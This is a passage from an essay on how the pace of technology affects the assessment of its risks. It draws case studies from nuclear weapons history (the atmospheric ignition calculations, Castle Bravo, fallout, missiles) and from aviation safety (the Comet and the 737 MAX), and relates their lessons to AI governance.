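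In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, the effect of acceleration depends on whether safety follows technology or the calendar. On the slower path, technology grows as A = (1 + t)^0.5, so the safety term (1 + t)^(−2) equals A^(−4). If safety follows technology as A^(−4), then speeding technology up to (1 + t)^1.5 makes the hazard rate (1 + t)^(−4.5). Cumulative risk is then about 0.29, and the chance of survival rises from 13.5% to 75%. If safety follows the calendar instead, the same acceleration reduces that chance to zero. The two assumptions give the same hazard rate at every moment on the slower path, so nobody could distinguish them by observing a technology that always advanced at that pace.

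## Nuclear weapons: dangers studied before and after first use

Nuclear weapons were first used in war twelve years after they were conceived. Before the first test, physicists ruled out the most extreme danger, that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Other dangers became known, or got a serious response, only after governments had built and tested the weapons for years.

### The timeline and the race with Germany

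In September 1933, just after Ernest Rutherford publicly dismissed atomic power, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a nucleus that absorbs one neutron gives off two, each of those can set off another reaction, and the number of reactions grows exponentially. Szilard saw that this might make a bomb possible, but he did not know which element would work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified one in December 1938, when they found that neutrons split uranium nuclei, a process called fission.

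| Event | Date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard conceives the chain reaction | September 1933 | |
| Hahn and Strassmann discover fission | December 1938 | 5 years 3 months |
| The United States tests the first bomb ("Trinity") | July 1945 | 6 years 7 months |
| The United States bombs Hiroshima | August 1945 | 3 weeks |
| The Soviet Union tests its first bomb | August 1949 | 4 years |

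The Americans did most of the work in the second half of the period between the discovery of fission and the Trinity test. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), their programme spent about $15 million in its first three years, under a slow and poorly run committee, and $1.8 billion in the next three. When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in spring 1943, its scientists expected the factories to take about two years to deliver enough uranium-235 and plutonium for a bomb. They planned their research around that date and counted every month of delay after it as a loss to the war effort.

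The United States worked quickly because it feared that Germany would build the bomb first. German scientists had discovered fission, and the German army had started a secret nuclear project in 1939. The US Army's official history, *Manhattan* (Jones, 1985), describes the country as in what was "believed to be a desperate race with Germany". The Germans had decided in 1942 against a full-scale bomb programme, and they never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test. By then the Americans were preparing to use the bomb against Japan, and the work did not slow down.

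The belief was mistaken but understandable. Ord points out that Germany had started early and had enough industry to build a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

Better information might not have slowed everyone down. Some American scientists might have stopped work if they had known that the German programme was making little progress. But Ord thinks that Germany would very likely have expanded its programme if it had known in 1942 what the Americans were doing. Ignorance also led to new dangers. In 1943 some leading scientists feared that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material, so they began working out how to make such poisons themselves. They dropped the idea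 when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it.

The difficulty of the physics and engineering set a minimum time for building the bomb, but the deadline came from a belief about a rival. Such a deadline leaves less time to assess risks even if the belief is false.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. They discussed a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would fuse nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and release far more energy. The American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* gives fear of German fusion weapons as one motive for the early American work.

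Teller asked whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse, in which case the reaction from a single explosion might spread through the whole atmosphere. The hydrogen in the oceans was a second worry. Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. But stopping the American project would not have removed the danger, since a German bomb could have started the same reaction.

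The question comes down to a balance of energy:

1. Nitrogen nuclei repel one another because they all carry a positive charge. At extremely high temperatures some of them collide hard enough to fuse, which releases energy.
2. This energy heats the surrounding air, where more nuclei may then fuse.
3. The hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Cool air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away.
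4. The reaction can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the X-rays remove it.

Bethe worked on the problem while Oppenheimer was away. He recalled finding ignition "incredibly unlikely" in an interview that Horgan published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Konopinski then made fuller calculations at Los Alamos. Time's *The Work of Many Men*, which summarises an account by Teller, dates Konopinski's proof to about when the laboratory opened in 1943.

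Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed that the nuclei reacted as often as theory allowed and that every reaction was the most energetic of the plausible ones. Even then, air at about 35 billion degrees, far hotter than anything a fission bomb produces, would have lost energy 60 times as fast as fusion supplied it. Because the physicists had overestimated the danger from each uncertain quantity, better measurements could only have made the result more reassuring.

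### The 1946 report

Most accounts cite a report on ignition by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, which is dated August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Because it came after the test, it cannot show exactly which arguments the physicists relied on in July 1945, although these were probably similar. Popular accounts often get the dates wrong. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023) puts the report about six months before the test, and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts Oppenheimer's 1942 trip to Michigan in 1943.

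The report defines a "safety factor", the rate at which the air loses energy divided by the rate at which fusion produces it. The factor shrinks as the temperature rises and is only about 1.6 at around 120 billion degrees. But a bomb would have to fission more than a thousand tonnes of material to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium and fissioned only a small part of it. In a larger ball of hot air, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would help stop the reaction.

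The report's opening summary calls a chain reaction in air impossible, but the conclusion is more cautious. It says the arguments make it "unreasonable to expect" that the reaction would spread, then adds three caveats. Some less simple form of burning might still sustain itself in the atmosphere, though the authors thought this a distant possibility. Even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. Finally, the authors wanted further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

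Bethe rejected the well-known story that the scientists put the chance of ignition at just under three in a million and went ahead. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the figure to a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on a conversation with Compton. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. When a radiation physicist repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

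### Were three years enough?

There is a strong case that scientists assessed the risk of igniting the atmosphere in time. Teller raised it three years before the first test, and Bethe soon had a convincing answer. The question required a few good theorists but no factory or long experiment, so the rush to build the bomb hardly affected the work. Because they concluded that there was no danger, nobody had to design a safeguard.

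Later evidence supports the answer. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the Oak Ridge laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen fuse, and found that they fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of 50 megatons, equivalent to 50 million tonnes of TNT, without igniting the atmosphere. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require both about twenty times as much deuterium as the water contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

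Ord accepts that the team took the danger seriously but criticises how it checked its calculation. Secrecy ruled out outside review, so the calculation received less scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper does. The people who checked it wanted the bomb for their country and may have been inclined to accept good news. According to Bethe, even Compton, who had to decide whether the work should continue, never saw the calculations. Secrecy also affected the later experiments. Wiescher and Langanke report that Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who made the measurements at Oak Ridge, was not told directly what they were for.

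The quality of the checking matters because a calculation can be wrong in ways it does not itself allow for. If the argument is sound, the risk is practically zero. The remaining risk is

P(the argument has a serious flaw) × P(ignition, given such a flaw).

If the first probability is 1% and the second is one in a thousand, the overall risk is one in 100,000, about three times the figure in Buck's story. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why further review can be worthwhile even when the calculation looks decisive. Ord suggests that the project could have set up a "red team" to make the best case against going ahead, and asked a separate group of its scientists to analyse the problem independently, neither of which would have broken secrecy.

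Some of those involved had doubts. Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb when he wrote this, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, saw the flash at Trinity and briefly thought that the atmosphere had caught fire.

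It is hard to say what outside review might have added. Early in 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, heard of a planned underwater test and worried that it might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and his fear was groundless. But he asked how anyone could justify even a slight risk of so large a disaster, a question the insiders had little reason to press. In this case rivalry harmed the assessment more through secrecy than through haste, because a longer schedule alone would not have ended the secrecy or brought in outsiders like Bridgman.

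### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, whereas Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as roughly 5 to 6. The designers had allowed for some error, but their estimated range was only 4 to 8 megatons, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work.

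The mistake concerned the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. Tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, then fuses readily with deuterium. The designers treated the rest of the lithium, lithium-7, as inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium and tritium and leave a neutron free to cause further reactions. According to Ord, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

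This was not the only bad prediction in the series. According to Sonicbomb, a website about nuclear tests, one device fell far short of its expected yield and two produced more than twice theirs.

Ord uses Bravo as evidence against trusting the ignition calculation. Bravo's designers had spent much longer on their work and knew more about fusion than anyone had in 1942, yet they still overlooked a crucial reaction. He thinks the chance of a major error should be below 1% before we accept a risk to everyone on Earth, and that after Bravo it is hard to believe the wartime team met that standard.

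This is a good argument, but the two calculations differed in kind. The designers of Bravo needed a best estimate for a complicated device. The ignition team needed only to show that one rate was lower than another, and could exaggerate the danger wherever it was unsure. A threefold error, like the one in Bravo's predicted yield, would have reduced the ignition team's margin from 60 to 20. Bravo does show that good physicists can leave out a reaction altogether, and that allowing for uncertainty in the reactions they include does not protect against this. It also shows that longer study does not guarantee a better assessment.

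### Dangers that came to light late

The atmosphere did not burn, but the weapons had other dangers. In the table, "recognition" means when governments or the public began to take a danger seriously.

| Danger | First warning | Recognition | Main response | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout | 1940 | 1954 | Partial test ban, 1963 | Secrecy, then rivalry |
| Electromagnetic pulse | 1945 | 1962 | Protection of military equipment from the 1960s | Lack of knowledge |
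| Accidents and unauthorised use | 1950 (first accident), 1958 (formal study) | 1961 | Locks from 1962, safer electrical designs from 1977 | Rivalry and rapid deployment |
| Nuclear winter | 1982 | 1983 | No specific safeguard | Lack of knowledge |

**Fallout** is the radioactive material that comes down after an explosion. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, whose memorandum of March 1940 set off the British bomb programme, warned that the wind would spread radioactive substances and kill civilians. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947), written at Los Alamos, estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the air worldwide. Both documents were secret.

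Most people learned of the danger through Castle Bravo. Its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the boat's crew died six months later. The US government took almost a year to publish an account of how far the fallout had spread. Within weeks of the test, Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a halt to testing, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water until August 1963. They had spent years arguing about how to verify a ban, and each side feared that the other would gain from a pause.

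By then the tests had done lasting damage. Wiescher and Langanke describe how neutrons from the explosions turned nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, whose concentration in the atmosphere roughly doubled in the 1960s. The 1946 report on ignition did not cover this reaction, which made no difference to the report's question of whether nitrogen could keep a fire going.

Speed played some part in the Bravo accident, since it came only sixteen months after the first test of a hydrogen device. But the warning of 1940 came fourteen years before Bravo, and the ban came nine years after it. With gaps that long, secrecy and rivalry explain much more of the delay than the pace of technology does.

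**Electromagnetic pulse** is a burst of radio energy that can damage electrical equipment. Fermi expected some such effect at Trinity, and the team shielded its instrument cables. But nobody understood how much stronger and wider the effect would be from an explosion high above the atmosphere. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime, and streetlights went out in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Physicists worked out the main mechanism afterwards. Gamma rays from the bomb knock electrons out of air molecules, and the electrons give off radio waves as they curve in the Earth's magnetic field.

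Armed forces then began to protect important equipment, while civilian power grids remained largely exposed for decades. The first delay occurred because people lacked knowledge that only a test or a much better theory could have supplied. The protection of power grids was slow because it costs money and no single owner bears the whole risk.

**Accidents and unauthorised use** were easier to foresee. The United States first lost a nuclear weapon in an air accident in 1950, and the Defense Department later listed 32 serious accidents up to 1980. In 1958 analysts at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, studied how an accident, a mistake or a rogue officer might cause a nuclear explosion. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented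 one from exploding.

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied troops had close access to many of them. Many bombs on American aircraft did not get such locks until the 1970s. The locks prevent unauthorized use but do not make a weapon safe in a crash or a fire. That required redesigning the electrical systems so that stray current could not set off the detonators. The first weapon with the full set of these safety features entered service in 1977.

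Speed probably mattered more here than for any other danger in the table. The American stockpile grew from about 2,400 weapons in 1955 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Crews could store the core of an early bomb apart from its explosives, but newer designs had the core sealed inside, which made them quicker to use and removed a simple protection. Commanders also resisted locks because they feared a weapon might fail when they needed it. The knowledge was available by 1958, so rivalry explains most of the delay after that date. Deployment was so rapid that thousands of weapons were already in service when the safeguards arrived.

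**Nuclear winter** is the cooling that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight around the world. Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke in 1982. In December 1983, a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan published calculations showing severe cooling after a large nuclear war. By then, the two superpowers had for about twenty years held arsenals big enough to burn hundreds of cities.

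The delay had little to do with secrecy, since anybody could have known that cities burn and that smoke blocks light. Earlier studies of how nuclear war would affect the atmosphere had concentrated on dust and the ozone layer, and American planners usually based their damage estimates on blast because they found fire harder to predict. Slower development would not necessarily have helped unless someone had used the extra years to ask what the smoke would do.

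Even after 1983, the size of the effect was uncertain. In comments on a national study of the subject, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued that the study had played down the uncertainty about how much smoke fires would produce. Ord thinks a nuclear winter could lead to human extinction, but says nobody knows how bad it would be or how long it would last. The only way to remove this danger is to have fewer weapons or not use them. Arsenals shrank from the late 1980s, mainly because relations between the superpowers improved.

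The margin was negative for all four dangers. The responsible governments had warnings about fallout and accidents but acted late. More time would have helped with these two dangers only if the governments had used it differently. Nobody had recognised the full danger of electromagnetic pulse or nuclear winter, so the assessment window had hardly opened.

### A short political window

The political consequences of the bomb got much less study than its physics. In 1941 Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small committee, and Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, told the scientists not to discuss policy. Ord considers this a large mistake, because much of the most insightful thinking about policy came from scientists.

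In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued that the Americans and British should tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, and bring them in as partners, to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was sympathetic and sent him to Winston Churchill, who rejected the idea. In July 1945, the day after Trinity, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman to give Japan a real chance to surrender before using the bomb, and to consider the danger of an arms race. The petition never reached Truman, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later.

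Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive, according to work by Zaidi and Dafoe summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). In 1946 an American committee proposed that an international body should control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to another work that Hatz reviews, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The United States would have kept its bombs until the new system was working, while the Soviet Union would have had to give up its chance of building any.

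The first Soviet test came three years later. Ord reports estimates that spying brought it forward by one to two years. Secrecy had therefore failed to keep the designs from the Soviet Union, though it had kept American scientists out of the policy debate. Because the Soviet Union got the designs anyway, Ord thinks Bohr's plan would have had little downside, but he is unsure whether it would have worked or whether it was a good idea given what people knew in 1944.

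The evidence doesn't show whether slower development would have helped diplomacy by giving it more time. Without the war, the United States might have built the bomb years later, perhaps after Stalin's death in 1953, and a different Soviet leader might have been easier to negotiate with. But the opportunity for diplomacy arose largely because the destruction of two cities had shocked people, and a slow, quiet programme might have produced no such shock and no serious proposals.

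### Missiles and decision time

In the mid-1950s a Soviet bomber needed many hours to reach the United States, and radar stations in the far north could have given a few hours' warning. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes. Detecting it and confirming the alarm might leave a president 10 or 15 minutes to decide on a response. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about 10 minutes, leaving almost no time to decide. Ord dates the first American intercontinental missile to 1959 and the first Soviet one to 1960, so the time to decide fell from hours to minutes within a few years.

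Losing time to respond to an attack is different from having little time to assess a technology's risks. Germany fired long-range rockets at London in 1944, and anyone who thought about arming such rockets with atomic bombs had about fifteen years to study the combination. Slower development would have postponed the problem but would not have reduced the missiles' speed.

Some remedies reduce the pressure to decide in minutes but do not give people more time to find out about a danger. Missiles on submarines at sea can survive a surprise attack, so a leader who has them does not need to respond before the first explosion. During the Cuban missile crisis, some messages between Washington and Moscow took hours, so the two governments set up a direct line in 1963.

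Short decision time adds to the state risk from large arsenals, since officers have only minutes to recognise a false alarm. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack after someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Within minutes, officers checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack. If the check had taken half an hour, real missiles would already have landed. Any system meant to speed up such decisions, including AI in nuclear command, has to work within the same few minutes.

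### What one case can show

Writers on AI often draw lessons from nuclear history. Hatz reviews 43 works that do so, on subjects from the first years of the bomb to arms control and the regulation of nuclear power. Critics object that the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon that depends on rare materials, whereas AI is software with uses throughout the economy and is developed mostly by private companies.

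Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, help people avoid approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Differences can also be informative. For example, many of the works she reviews consider an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and several conclude that inspectors would find software much harder to monitor than uranium.

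This is a reasonable defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but it gives less support to predictions. Hatz selected works that draw recommendations from the nuclear case, so her review cannot show whether nuclear history is a better guide to AI than some other history. She also reports the limits that their authors acknowledge: there is only one case, the historical record may be biased, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

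Ord argues that AI safety work has to happen alongside development. Some people have suggested building more capable AI first and doing the safety work just before systems become dangerous, but he thinks a developer could not count on having that time. Important ideas leaked from Los Alamos within roughly two months to two years, despite wartime security. If AI secrets leaked as quickly, rivals would be close behind and the developer would have almost no lead to use for safety work. The argument depends on how good future spies and defences are, and Ord concedes that Soviet spying may have been unusually successful.

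The ignition calculation disproves the idea that a fast, urgent project never has time to assess a danger, and Bravo disproves the idea that more study always produces a reliable answer. But one history cannot show how often urgent projects manage to assess their dangers, or how often further study fails. The dangers in the table all arose among the same few governments, under the same rivalry and much the same secrecy, so they are not independent observations. Ord calls the wartime bomb programmes "something of a natural experiment" because five major powers attempted the same task, but only one of them built a weapon during the war, so we can learn much more from the experiment about building a bomb than about assessing its risks. Speed, secrecy and rivalry also rose together in the 1940s, so it is very hard to tell from this case alone how much of the harm came from speed.

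## Aviation: learning from repeated accidents

Aviation has had thousands of accidents, most of them public, whereas the nuclear case is a single history, much of it secret. Investigators have explained a large share of the aviation accidents. Aviation is the standard example of learning by doing, because people discovered many of the dangers of flying only when aircraft crashed.

### Laws that followed crashes

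Orville Wright made the first sustained powered flight on 17 December 1903, but the United States had no federal law on aviation safety for more than 22 years afterwards. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), early pilots flew 200 to 500 feet above the ground to follow roads and railways, and landed at night by the light of bonfires. Nearly three dozen airmail pilots died in crashes between 1918 and 1927 (Klein, 2021, *How America’s Aviation Industry Got Its Start Transporting Mail*).

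| Law | What happened first | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | Two decades of routine fatal accidents, then pressure from aviation businesses | Pilot licences, airworthiness certificates, traffic rules, navigation aids, accident investigation |
| Civil Aeronautics Act, 1938 | Crashes that killed the football coach Knute Rockne (1931) and Senator Bronson Cutting (1935) | An independent authority, with a board to investigate accidents and recommend ways to prevent them |
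| Federal Aviation Act, August 1958 | A collision over the Grand Canyon that killed 128 people (June 1956) | One independent agency responsible for air safety and the use of airspace |

The industry asked for the first law. FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a profile of the lawyer who helped to write the act and then ran the new Aeronautics Branch, says that businesses with an interest in air transport pushed the government to set safety standards. MacCracken issued the first regulations on 31 December 1926, seven months after the act. Pilots and owners who applied for licences by the following May could operate as before until July. The response therefore took about a year once it began, and nearly all of the delay came earlier. Few people flew as passengers before 1926, so that delay did less harm than its length suggests.

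The Grand Canyon collision is better evidence that air traffic can grow faster than safeguards. Both airliners were flying under visual rules, so the pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. American air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, but little had been done about mid-air collisions, according to the FAA's own history. In April and May 1958, two more collisions, both between airliners and military jets, killed another 61 people. The day after the second, Senator Mike Monroney introduced his bill to create a new aviation agency. The agency, which could manage civil and military traffic together, began work on 31 December 1958, two and a half years after the Grand Canyon collision and after American airlines had started flying jets.

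### The long-run record

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) measured the risk of flying as deaths per passenger boarding. According to MIT News' *Study*, they used figures from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the Flight Safety Foundation and the World Bank, and counted deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Barnett prefers this measure to deaths per mile because it shows how likely someone with a boarding pass is to die on the journey.

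| Period | Boardings per death | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk has fallen by about 7% a year, halving every decade, and is now 39 times lower than in the first period. The improvement began before 1968. *Airline Safety* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989) found that the risk of death per flight on established US airlines fell tenfold between the early 1960s and 1977–86.

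These figures show what happened but not why. Barnett suggests collision-avoidance systems, training and the work of regulators as explanations, but the study does not test them. It did find that in 2018–2022 the death risk per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the third of its three groups of countries as in the first. Airlines everywhere buy many of the same aircraft models, so much of the difference probably comes from how they train crews, maintain aircraft and manage traffic.

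Figures for a single year are a poor guide to the trend, because a few crashes can change the total. IATA (2026) put the fatality risk at 0.17 per million flights in 2025, almost three times the 0.06 of 2024. Over five-year periods, fatal accidents have still become rarer, falling from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to Airways.

### Are new aircraft more dangerous at first?

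Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations. The rates below are the last ten-year averages it gives for each generation. The series ends around 1981 for the first generation and around 2008 for the second, when those jets were making few flights.

| Generation | In service from | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights | Aircraft destroyed per million flights |
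|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early jets | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, better navigation | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computerised controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Comparing the first generation with the fourth overstates how much the aircraft themselves improved safety, because training, weather forecasting and traffic control also improved in between. Comparing the third and fourth generations is better, since both averages cover the same ten years, though fourth-generation aircraft are newer and their operators may differ. Airbus has a commercial interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Its figures also leave out that year's deadliest crash, in which a fourth-generation Air India jet killed 260 people, because investigators had not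 yet classified the cause.

Aircraft age also matters. In Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2016* (2017), the accident rate for second-generation jets fell to a sustained low of about 0.7 but had risen to 1.11 by the end of the series. An anonymous contributor to the pilots' forum thread *Airbus technology defects* blames old airframes and the sale of old jets to weaker airlines, which is plausible, though the source is weak.

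The Airbus data cannot show whether a generation of aircraft is more dangerous in its first years, because each series starts in the tenth year and each point averages the previous ten years. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2005) plotted accident rates against years since introduction. In that chart, which Boeing dropped two editions later, the rates start high and fall steeply within a few years.

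This pattern is partly due to the small number of flights. Suppose a new generation makes 200,000 flights in its first year and its true rate is one fatal accident per million flights. There is an 82% chance that it has no fatal accidents that year, which gives a recorded rate of zero. But a single fatal accident would give a recorded rate of 5 per million, five times the true rate. For this reason, Airbus uses dotted lines in its 2017 edition for years with fewer than a million flights.

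Still, the early danger was probably real. Pilots who moved from propeller aircraft to jets had to learn how differently jets behave. The Airbus A320, the first of the fourth generation, had fatal crashes in 1988, 1990 and 1992, when few were in service. If each generation starts badly but ends up safer than the last, replacing aircraft faster gives passengers the better design sooner, but they also spend more of their time on designs that nobody knows well.

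### Did faster change make flying less safe?

Airliners' performance improved fastest before they became very safe. The DC-3, a propeller aircraft of the 1930s, cruised at about 180 miles per hour, and the first jet airliner reached 480 in 1952. Today's jets are less than a quarter faster. Nearly all of the 39-fold fall in risk came after cruising speeds levelled off.

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues that safety depended on this stability. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) starts with the limits of testing. US regulators expect a critical system to fail less than once in a billion flight hours, and testing one system for that long would take 114,000 years. Engineers therefore rely on backups. If each of two units has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But the failures may not be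 independent, because a flock of birds can hit two engines at once. Engineers cannot identify every such connection with the confidence that a figure of one in a billion requires.

Yet airliners have proved about as reliable as the calculations predicted. Downer argues that this is because regulators really rely on the record of earlier aircraft. A new airliner differs only slightly from models that have already made millions of flights. Manufacturers put computerised controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Because designs change so little, a lesson from one crash still applies to the next model.

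Downer's counterexample is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which broke with nearly every convention. Only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000, a rate of 20 per million flights. Because this rate is based on a single accident, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.5 to 111 per million. Even the low end is more than three times the current rate for third-generation jets, but it is below the rate of 1.11 for the second generation, to which Airbus assigns Concorde. The record therefore fits Downer's argument but doesn't prove that Concorde was less safe than the ordinary jets of its time.

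Some technical changes clearly made flying safer. Airbus reports that the rate of fatal crashes in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87% from the second generation of aircraft to the third, and it attributes much of the drop to better displays and terrain warnings. Adopting this equipment sooner would have saved lives. Adding new safety equipment to a familiar aircraft therefore seems to have been much less risky than introducing a new kind of aircraft.

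Rapid change in the industry could also be dangerous when the aircraft stayed the same. After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, the FAA had to review hundreds of applications from new ones. Barnett and Higgins found that in 1979–86 the death risk per flight was twelve times as high on new jet airlines as on established ones. Most of the new airlines had no fatal accidents, so the excess came from a few of them, but it was statistically significant. They estimated that it cut the recent progress in domestic jet safety by nearly half.

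### The de Havilland Comet

The British-built de Havilland Comet, the world's first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. It flew so high that the air in its cabin had to be kept at a much higher pressure than the air outside. On every flight, the metal skin stretched as the aircraft climbed and relaxed as it came down. Repeated loads can crack metal that would easily survive any one of them, a process engineers call fatigue.

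De Havilland did test the Comet's fuselage for fatigue. Its engineers first pumped a section up to twice the normal pressure to check its strength. In 1953, with the Comet already in service, they put the same section through repeated cycles of ordinary pressure, and it lasted about 18,000 cycles. But the earlier overload had slightly stretched the metal around the openings, which made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft carrying passengers. The test therefore overstated how long those aircraft would last.

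On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing 35 people, and the airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights. Investigators could not find the cause, but they thought an engine fire was likely. Engineers made dozens of modifications to guard against that and other possible causes, and flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the British government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

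Government scientists at Farnborough then put a complete Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. The fuselage split open within weeks, after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, 1,221 of them real. The two lost aircraft had made 1,290 and 900 flights. Wreckage from the sea off Elba showed that the first crack in the aircraft lost there had started at the corner of a roof opening for aerials. Popular accounts usually blame square passenger windows instead, as does Downer.

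A strengthened Comet returned to service in October 1958, the same month Boeing's rival 707 entered service. By then de Havilland had lost its lead, and American manufacturers had learned from the British investigation without having to fund it.

Speed does not explain the original mistake very well. Almost three years passed between the Comet's first flight and its first paying passengers, and engineers had studied metal fatigue since the nineteenth century. Testing an undamaged fuselage in a water tank for a few weeks would probably have revealed the weakness before 1952. The haste came after the first of the two crashes, when BOAC returned the Comet to service within ten weeks, with official approval, although nobody knew why the crashed plane had broken up.

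### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 first carried passengers in 1968, so by 2010 it was a mature technology. That December, Airbus launched a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. In July 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy many Airbus aircraft. Boeing had been considering an entirely new design, but within weeks it committed to putting new engines on the 737. The resulting aircraft, the 737 MAX, entered service in May 2017.

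The fatal flaw developed in four steps:

1. The new engines were larger, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. When the nose was already pointing steeply up, the engines tended to push it up further.
2. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. In the original plan, MCAS acted only if one sensor detected a steep angle and another detected high g-forces, and it could move the tail by just 0.6 degrees.
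3. In 2016 test pilots found a similar problem at low speed. Boeing removed the g-force condition and let MCAS move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time.
4. From then on, a single faulty angle sensor could make MCAS push the nose down again and again.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. But Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training for the MAX, and it got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had also delegated much of the assessment to Boeing employees, and key FAA officials did not know how powerful MCAS had become.

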